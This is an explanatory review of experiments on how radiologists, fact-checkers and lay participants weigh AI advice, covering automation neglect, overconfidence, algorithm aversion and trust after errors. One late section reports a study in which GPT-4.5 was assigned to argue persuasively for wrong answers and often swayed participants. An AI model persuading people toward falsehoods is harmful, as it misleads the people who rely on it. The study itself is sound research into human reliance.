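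Discounting the AI's advice and ignoring the information it shares with the doctor are errors that can offset each other. A doctor who ignores the overlap but also gives the ratio of 6 a weight of one half ends up at 38%, close to the correct 33%. This is luck, though, because the overlap sometimes reverses what the AI's number means. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that is mild evidence that the patient has it. But if the doctor has seen a distinct shadow and is already at 60%, and the AI usually gives a probability well above 30% when such a shadow is real disease, then the 30% is a reason for the doctor to lower her estimate. If she ignores the overlap, she raises it instead, and giving the AI less weight only makes that mistaken increase smaller.

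### The experiment

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose old cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients. Most worked through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. They saw each patient's chest X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both.

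The AI was CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each possible finding. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at its predictions for 50 example X-rays and had to answer questions about the AI correctly. They then used a slider to give their own probability for each finding, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

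The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, because each has a weakness. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw every patient only once, so nobody could remember an earlier reading, but the researchers couldn't compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without AI. The 33 Vietnamese radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Memory doesn't seem to have distorted the repeated readings much, since radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

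Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the opinions of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with those specialists. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

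### A better reader that didn't help

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Most radiologists would have matched the specialists more closely by copying the AI. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

The AI's lead depends partly on who defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, instead of the specialists' judgment, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard may favor the participants, since they could share habits that the specialists don't have. The specialists' standard put the AI at a disadvantage, because they had the patients' histories, which the AI wasn't given.

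When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but they became no more accurate. Their average error, measured as the distance between the stated probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1), was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and the AI raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.003. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%. The AI also made radiologists about 4% slower.

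The average effect of AI assistance combines gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help when it gave a finding a probability near zero, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. Those who had been unsure on their own tended to benefit, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong tended to do worse.

Neither using extra information correctly nor merely discounting it should make people less accurate on average, so the losses when the AI was uncertain must have another cause. The explanation that fits better is that radiologists neglected how much of the AI's information they already had. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although a correct user would have lowered them. Fear of liability fits less well. It might lead radiologists to raise their estimates on the AI's advice but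 never to lower them, yet they did lower them when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

### Estimating the two weights

To measure both mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. They first trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions together. This gave them an estimate of what an ideal user of both would have said. They then fitted an equation that the economist David Grether developed to describe how people revise beliefs:

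log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without AI)

Here b is the weight on the AI and d is the weight on the radiologist's own reading. An ideal user has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as giving the AI less weight than one's own reading (b < d), and automation bias as giving it more (b > d). They fitted the equation under different assumptions about what the radiologists took into account.

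| Assumption | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own reading (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| They allow for it, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| They allow for it across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| They ignore it, and their unaided probabilities are recalibrated | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Of the first three versions, the one in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted the data far better than the other two. With those weights, the doctor who starts at 20% and sees a signal with a ratio of 6 would reach 32%. She would need a ratio of about 109 to get past 50%, whereas someone who used the signal correctly would need just over 4. For a finding that 15% of patients have, a ratio of 109 corresponds to an AI prediction of about 95%, so a typical radiologist who was fairly sure that a patient was healthy would hardly ever have changed her mind.

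Another test grouped the readings by the result expected if radiologists neglected shared information. The ideal user in the last column is the one from the statistical model.

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Could go either way | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Hurts | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

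The actual changes have the signs the theory predicts, but they sum to almost exactly zero, which is why the AI seemed to have no effect on average. An ideal user would have reduced the average error by about a third.

The case for automation neglect depends heavily on taking radiologists' stated probabilities literally, as the last row of the table of weights shows. People use probability scales differently, and a radiologist who says 5% may be wrong more often than one time in 20. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after converting each unaided probability into the frequency with which the finding was present. The two weights became almost equal. On those figures, radiologists gave too little weight to all the evidence and hardly favoured their own reading over the AI's. Neglect of shared information is better supported, because the version that ignores the overlap still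 fitted best after the conversion, and uncertain AI predictions still made radiologists less accurate.

A low weight also doesn't show why radiologists discounted the advice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly about the advice or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. Only 16% said in a closing survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust was uncommon. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) points out that overconfidence in one's own reading could produce the same low weight.

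### A person or the AI, but rarely both

If radiologists can't combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment well, a hospital might do better to use the two separately. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for airspace opacity, in which the AI's prediction for each X-ray determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's help. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, a ratio they estimated from the radiologists' own treatment decisions.

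The earlier results suggest that a radiologist with AI is the best choice for few X-rays. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its help makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is even more accurate and costs nothing. When the AI is uncertain, a radiologist is more accurate than the AI, but only if she doesn't see its prediction.

If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost grows, the share of cases that need a radiologist rises to 51%, and radiologists should read most of those without the AI. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone, the most accurate policy makes fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per patient. If radiologists were ideal users of the AI, the best policy would instead give them a rapidly growing share of cases to read with it once a miss cost more than $100.

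These results apply to one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. If the AI can confidently rule out lung problems but not rib problems, a radiologist still has to look at the image, and the hospital saves little. Agarwal and colleagues also note that radiologists might read differently if they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases. The conclusion that radiologists should work without the AI's help depends on how they use that help now, so training that corrected their mistakes would weaken it.

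Rajpurkar has since argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol (described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*). One of their three models assigns some cases to the AI, some to radiologists and some to both. Eisemann and colleagues considered a similar division, in which mammograms tagged "normal" would be left unread. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test their models in pilot programmes first, and Topol said it was still early for a definitive assessment.

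### Who benefits, and what practice might teach

The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, with 48% becoming more accurate on the two main findings. A hospital that could predict who would benefit could give the AI only to them. Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictors among 140 of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained. Previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict this either. According to Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'*, the only reliable predictor was the AI's accuracy.

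*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) considers two traits together in all 227 radiologists, unaided accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her average accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI, which is as large as the average gain across the 15 findings in this analysis. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more. Martin measured the traits on one set of patients and the unaided performance used to calculate the gain on another, because a radiologist who had a bad day would otherwise look both less skilled and more helped. The link with calibration was not statistically significant in several of the additional checks, including one limited to 140 radiologists.

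Radiologists may do better with AI in practice than they did in this experiment, where the tool was new to them and no patient's care depended on their answers. Unfamiliarity is the more serious concern. About 60% had used some AI tool before, but this one gave only a number and marked nothing on the image. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said that they learned a tool's typical mistakes by using it. The low stakes probably matter less, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

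The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study accepted more of the AI's blood-clot flags over time, but they may have had few opportunities to learn from errors. Only 3.8% of the patients whose scans the AI had analysed returned for another such scan within 30 days, and a clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, since treatment may have dissolved the clot.

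Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that repetition alone helped. The Vietnamese radiologists used the AI in four sessions over at least six weeks, and its effect on their accuracy did not change significantly between sessions. But six weeks is short compared with years of daily work, and structured training may achieve more than repetition. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes two field experiments with novices learning to diagnose cancer in a teaching hospital. Those who had the AI both during training and when making diagnoses afterwards were the most accurate group, approaching the level of experienced radiologists. Training with the AI also made novices less likely to depart from its correct advice. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training about AI, and only 11% said they had received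 a lot.

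## Fact-checking and age-guessing experiments: distrust of the model or overconfidence in oneself

The radiologists who gave an AI's probabilities too little weight may have underestimated the AI or overestimated their own skill at reading images. Evidence that the model is accurate would correct only the first mistake. To correct the second, they would need to learn how often they are wrong.

Distrust of the model and overconfidence in oneself can produce the same answer. Suppose a person starts out undecided about whether a statement is true. Her own evidence counts three to one against it, and an AI's signal counts four to one in favour. She should end up at odds of 4/3, a probability of 57%, and call it true. If she gives the AI's signal half its proper weight in log odds, it counts as only two to one, and she ends up at 40%. She also ends up at roughly 40% if she weights the AI correctly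 but gives her own evidence about 1.6 times its proper weight. The two mistakes have different effects when her own evidence is weak. With no evidence of her own, an overconfident person follows the AI fully, while a distrustful person still gives it too little weight.

### Fact-checking with a calibrated AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used fact-checking to distinguish distrust of the model from overconfidence in oneself. The August 2026 version describes a two-stage experiment, with 1,501 online participants in the first stage and 2,000 different ones in the second. Participants read statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true, and used a slider to give the probability that each was true. They could search the web, and they saw the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more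 accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning a $20 prize.

The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers calibrated its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding.

The first stage measured V(x), the share of statements people classify correctly when the AI's stated probability is x. Someone who followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, which is 90% at both x = 0.9 and x = 0.1. Someone who used all their information properly would do at least that well, because they could always copy the AI. Where V(x) is lower, people are making a mistake in how they use the advice.

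Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had copied the AI. They did better than the AI when it gave a probability of 50%, and so offered no guidance. In those cases, they were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

Participants also checked less themselves when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it gave it a 50% chance of being true. This is sensible up to a point, since a search is unlikely to overturn a prediction that is nearly always right. Searching less and then overruling the AI anyway is harder to defend. Of the statements participants rated certainly false, 29% were true, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worst among people who had not used outside sources.

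In the second stage, participants spent 45 seconds on a statement when they saw the AI's probability and 48 when they didn't. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this lost effort made participants' own evidence only 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated below 25%. Effort can fall much more in other settings. They cite a study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice cut effort by nearly 40%.

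### How the researchers traced the cause

The curve V(x) shows that people respond too little to confident advice, but either distrust of the model or overconfidence in oneself could produce it. To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues used the second stage, in which every participant judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it.

When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they had only their own evidence and the overall share of true statements, so their answers differed because their evidence differed. The researchers checked how often the statements that received a given answer were true, and treated that frequency as the probability that the evidence justified. For example, if the statements people rated 95% likely to be true were true 80% of the time, the evidence behind those ratings justified a rating of 80%.

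Participants gave no unaided answer on the statements shown with the AI's probability, so the researchers inferred each person's own evidence by matching the rank of answers to the rank of evidence. They assumed that, for similar statements and similar effort, people had the same mix of strong and weak evidence whether or not they saw the AI's probability. Someone whose answer was higher than 70% of the answers was therefore taken to have evidence more favourable than 70% of the evidence. The researchers could then estimate what people answer for each combination of their own evidence and the AI's probability, and compare those answers with the ones from a statistical model that made the best use of both.

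Participants responded far too strongly to their own evidence and almost correctly to the AI. In the updating formula from the radiology experiment, where both weights should be one, they gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI a weight of 0.8. The radiologists had given their own reading nearly its full weight and the AI only about a quarter of its proper weight. Correcting only how participants used their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only how they used the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. An ideal user would have gained 2.2 points.

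The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. More importantly, it assumes that the slider answers show what people really believed. Whether a person calls a statement true depends on the ratio of the weights she gives to her own evidence and to the AI's, not their size. Someone who gave her own evidence its proper weight of 1 and the AI's only 0.5 would therefore make the same true-or-false choices as the participants. If she also habitually pushed the slider further than her real belief, she would report the same numbers, even though her problem was distrust of the AI rather than overconfidence in herself. Exaggerating lowered participants' chances of winning a prize, which counts against this reading, but the stakes were small and some people may still have used the slider carelessly.

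### Three signals did as well as exact probabilities

The second stage also compared five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, in random order.

| Who decided | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People shown the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People shown one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI where it was confident, people alone elsewhere | 74.7% |
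| The AI where it was confident, people shown its probability elsewhere | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues call the three-signal version "Stoplight", but participants saw no colours. If the AI's probability was below 40%, they saw 24%, the average for that range. If it was between 40% and 68%, they saw 57%, and if it was above 68%, they saw 81%. The experiment therefore tested how much detail people need, and it can't show how they would react to a red label.

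The shape of V(x) explains why so little detail was enough. Suppose the designer replaces two AI probabilities, 30% and 90%, with their average of 60%. If V(x) is a straight line between them, people's average accuracy stays the same. If it curves upwards at the ends, their accuracy falls. The measured curve bends upwards overall but is close to straight within each of the three ranges, so merging the figures inside a range barely reduces accuracy. Predictions made this way from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results for all five arrangements.

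A designer might try to overcome people's stubbornness by exaggerating the AI's figures, for instance by showing 100% whenever the real figure is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the figures at face value, but that accuracy would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the figures meant. That is below the 73.5% people achieved with the real figures in the first stage.

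The same curve can be used to estimate how people would do with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked. If people saw Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves, they would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time, more than three points below Sol alone. With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision did not lower accuracy. The best division of labour with Sol would leave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be 86.7% accurate, hardly better than Sol alone.

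No participant has worked with Sol in this task, and the estimate assumes that people would treat a 95% from the new model as they treated a 95% from the old one. They might defer more after repeatedly seeing it proved right. But participants in the first experiment saw the right answer every time, and their accuracy barely improved with practice.

### A bare recommendation about a face

Most flags come without a probability. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the source of the advice), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid studied how people respond to a bare recommendation. They showed 377 US residents photographs of 160 people, half of them over 21. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw a message reading "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their estimate. The July 2026 version of the experiment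 produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases before they saw its advice and in 66% after. Even with the advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI, so nearly everyone would have been more accurate by copying it.

Participants left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. The size of the average change depended on how firm the first estimate was and whether the AI's recommendation matched it. The last column below shows the change implied by Bayes' rule, given how often the AI makes each recommendation for people over and under 21. This calculation assumes that the AI's evidence doesn't overlap with what the participant saw.

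| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Over 21 | Less than 1 point | 0 to 6 points up |
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 29 points up | 4 points up |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 8 points up | 24 points up |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 20 points down | 7 points down |

People hardly changed their answers when the advice confirmed a firm view. When it contradicted one, they changed their answers a lot on average, although this average combines people who ignored the advice with others who changed their minds completely. They changed their answers much less when they were unsure and the advice leaned the other way, and in these cases they wasted the most information.

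By the formula, people with firm views overreacted when the advice contradicted them. But many of their first estimates were probably much too extreme, given that participants were right only 62% of the time. If someone's first estimate was 2.5% but their evidence really justified 30%, the correct final estimate would be 54%, and a person who moved only to 32% would still have discounted the advice.

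Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule describes the averages better than the usual formula. A person treats "more likely over 21" as a condition her estimate should meet, such as being at least 50%. She leaves her estimate alone if it already meets the condition, and otherwise moves it part of the way there. In the best-fitting version, people read "more likely over 21" as at least 68% and move about 41% of the way. Someone who starts at 10% would end up at about 34%, and someone who starts at 70% would not move.

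This rule suggests that people can discount a model's advice without distrusting it or being overconfident in themselves. A radiologist who already thinks a patch of tissue is probably cancerous may see a flag on it as agreement and leave her estimate unchanged, although a second source of evidence should make her more certain. She may do this even if she trusts the AI and judges her own ability correctly, because she can't tell from the flag how much more certain she should be. However, the usual formula predicted answers better than this rule for 38% of participants.

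### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Kovach and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of the participants that the AI was correct about 76% of the time and more accurate than most people. They also showed this group figures on the AI's reliability with every recommendation. They gave the other half no information about its accuracy.

| | Told the accuracy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 189 |
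| AI accuracy they estimated afterwards | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Estimates left unchanged | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Final accuracy | 66.3% | 66.1% |

Telling people the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how they used its advice. It also hardly changed their view of the AI, since people who had read that it was 76% accurate still put its accuracy at 68% on average. The comparison shows that stating a model's accuracy is a weak remedy, but it leaves open whether people would use the advice differently if they believed the figure.

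In the survey at the end, participants who rated the AI as more accurate had given its advice more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first estimates had given it less. The two links were about equally strong. The average weight was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means ignoring contrary advice and 1 means moving all the way to the estimate it seems to require. Rating the AI's accuracy ten percentage points higher went with 0.034 more weight, and ten more points of self-confidence on a 100-point scale went with 0.028 less.

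If the first link is causal, correcting everyone's estimate of the AI's accuracy from about 68% to the true 76% would raise the average weight only to about 0.37. The link may not be causal, because people answered the survey after 160 rounds, and those who had often followed the AI had reason to describe it as accurate.

The two beliefs could also reinforce each other, though the experiment offers little evidence that they do. Participants got no feedback, so someone who was sure of her answer might count every disagreement as an error by the AI and trust it less afterward. After rejecting advice that contradicted a firm view, participants changed their next estimate only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But most of that gap disappears once the analysis accounts for some people rarely changing any estimate.

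### What remains of the case for distrust

A low initial opinion of the model probably causes some discounting, but these experiments give little reason to think it is the main cause among lay people. The fact-checking experiment can't rule out a larger role where people know nothing about the model, because its participants had already learned that the AI's probabilities were calibrated and answered questions about this, which removed much of the reason for distrust. The experiment does show that even people who know how reliable the advice is will discount it if they overrate their own evidence.

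Other studies of self-assessment had similar results. In an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, *Knowing About Knowing*, 2023, as described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). Caplin, Deming and colleagues, who devised the face-age task, report in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2025) that among equally able people, AI most helped those who judged their own ability accurately. Their experiment had 732 participants, according to INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* The researchers calculate that if everyone knew their own ability, AI would reduce the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it does now.

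There is also some evidence that people don't distrust AI advice more than human advice. Kovach and colleagues re-analysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave lay people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants changed their estimates by similar amounts under both labels. A general reluctance to take advice would explain this more easily than a low opinion of machines.

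### From online participants to experts

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that amateurs overestimate themselves but are open to advice, while professionals know their own ability and distrust outside advice. This hypothesis would reconcile their result with the radiologists' weights, but those weights support it only weakly, since they became almost equal once the earlier study converted stated probabilities into actual frequencies. The fact-checkers' weights depend on a similar conversion, so part of the contrast between amateurs and professionals may come from how each group uses a probability scale. Few of the radiologists said they thought the AI was inaccurate, which also fits poorly with the idea that professionals distrust it.

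A small experiment with tutors suggests that people are overconfident in their own judgment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants also saw answers from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
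| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong although the AI was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong when the AI was also wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Without help, the tutors did no better than the other participants, so they had no good reason to overrule the AI more often. They resisted its errors more, but it was right four times in five, so they had more chances to lose by resisting than to gain. The tutors were 22 years old on average, so the findings may not apply to experienced professionals. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how accurate the tutors thought they were, or how accurate they thought the AI was.

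Feeling like an expert may be enough to produce this resistance. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that experts reject advice mainly because they feel competent. In their own experiment on personal finance, participants who rated their expertise highly accepted less and less of an AI's advice over time, although all of it was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld advice on some decisions. The researchers had picked those decisions at random, so the advice it did give was no better. Participants who rated their expertise as low tended to accept less advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it.

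Wolczynski and colleagues think the self-described experts tired of weighing each recommendation against their own opinion. If so, a professional who handles dozens of cases a day could reject good advice because considering it is a burden, even if she trusts the model and knows her own limits. None of the participants learned whether the advice had been right, and doctors often don't find out either.

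Online participants and radiologists both under-respond to AI advice. Both also tend to adjust more when the advice contradicts a firm view, though Kovach and colleagues' evidence for this in radiologists is more tentative. The explanation that people overrate their own judgment is less safe to apply to radiologists, because they have years of training and their readings deserve more weight than an online participant's guess about someone's age. To test whether radiologists overrate their own readings, a hospital could show some of them their own error rates and others the AI's, then see which group makes better use of the AI's advice.

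## How trust in a model forms and what corrects it

A hospital can better correct a radiologist's beliefs about an AI if it knows how they formed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scheme for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

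| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how worrying the image was. Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five correct examples, then saw the same pattern with false marks on brain scans.

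Ten correct suggestions in a row are a good reason to trust an AI. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the next 40 images, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. A reader who expected it to do better than 70% was reasoning sensibly from a sequence the researchers had arranged. A sales demonstration with hand-picked cases could mislead a hospital in the same way.

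The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the good start, because no group saw errors at the start. Every image also came with a suggestion, so there are no unaided readings to show how difficult the 12 images were. The AI's errors misled readers, but readers also discounted its good advice, and each group disagreed with about one in five of its correct suggestions. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of the 40 images right, while copying every suggestion would get 70%.

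### Avoiding a better forecaster after seeing it err

People who see a model's mistakes can end up trusting it too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, another saw a statistical model's 15 forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

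Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. The same happened when people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Even participants who had watched the model beat the human forecaster chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of four comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

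In the first study, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its forecasts, and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors hardly changed people's confidence in themselves. The task may have made the model look worse than it was. Its forecasts missed by 23 percentile points on average, so participants saw an error on nearly every student. They had also been told beforehand that "thoughtful analysts" built the model.

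Overconfidence in their own forecasts also contributed. In another study, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentile points of the truth, an easier target than the others had. They felt more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although they were no less confident in the model. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was another person's forecasts.

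*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a milder response in an experiment with a generative tool. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of the chance at the success rate seen |
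|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell by six cents while the value of the opportunity people were bidding on fell by 20. People kept using the tool after a few errors, but they undervalued it most when it performed best. Self-doubt may explain part of the gap between bids and value, since people had to write the tool's instructions. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. Bids were 23 cents after failures on the easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on the hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

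### Confident mistakes and slow recovery

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to track trust from one answer to the next. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and learned the result at once. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and more confident when it was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, despite stated confidence of 70% or more.

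This group later bet 5 cents on average, judged 78% of the answers correctly, and gained 4.0 cents per question. A group that saw no such errors bet 7 cents on average, judged 89% correctly, and gained 5.2 cents per question. Another group saw five correct answers with very low confidence figures. That also reduced trust, but by less, and the group gained 4.2 cents per question.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

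| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets. Five errors cut bets by about a fifth, and bets had not recovered by the end of the game, at least 25 questions after the last error. They stayed low even though these participants had by then relearned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as people who had never seen the errors.

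Starting with ten answers whose confidence figures were reliable did not protect the AI's reputation. However, the researchers did not compare the same errors at the beginning and end of the game, so the results can't show whether early errors do more damage than late ones. Evidence on first impressions is limited, but von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which a good first impression of an AI led people to over-rely on it.

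### Chatbots and the need for feedback

A chatbot may not need a good record to win people's trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave participants 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of these with the language model GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

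| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Right answers revealed after each conversation? | Switched to the chatbot's answer after it had been right four times | Switched after it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The chatbot's past accuracy affected people's decisions only when they learned the right answers as they went. Without that feedback, unsure participants followed a chatbot that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right, even though they rated the first as being wrong more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0).

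Even participants who received feedback made far from ideal use of the chatbot's advice. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a person can pick the answer it didn't give. Yet 61% of unsure participants adopted the answer of a chatbot they had just seen fail four times, while about 40% would have switched by chance.

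Feedback can also do harm when the chatbot's record is good. When the chatbot argued for the wrong answer, two-thirds of the confident participants gave up their right one if feedback had confirmed the chatbot's four earlier successes, compared with 38% of those who had seen the same successes without confirmation. Jones and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so this is better evidence than Dratsch's experiment that a short good record makes people easier to mislead. Participants learned from the feedback how far to trust the chatbot in general, but not how to recognise its mistakes.

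Another experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who also had to argue for an assigned answer. Participants always learned the right answers. When they disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they switched to the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. By the last question, a chatbot that had been right every time persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

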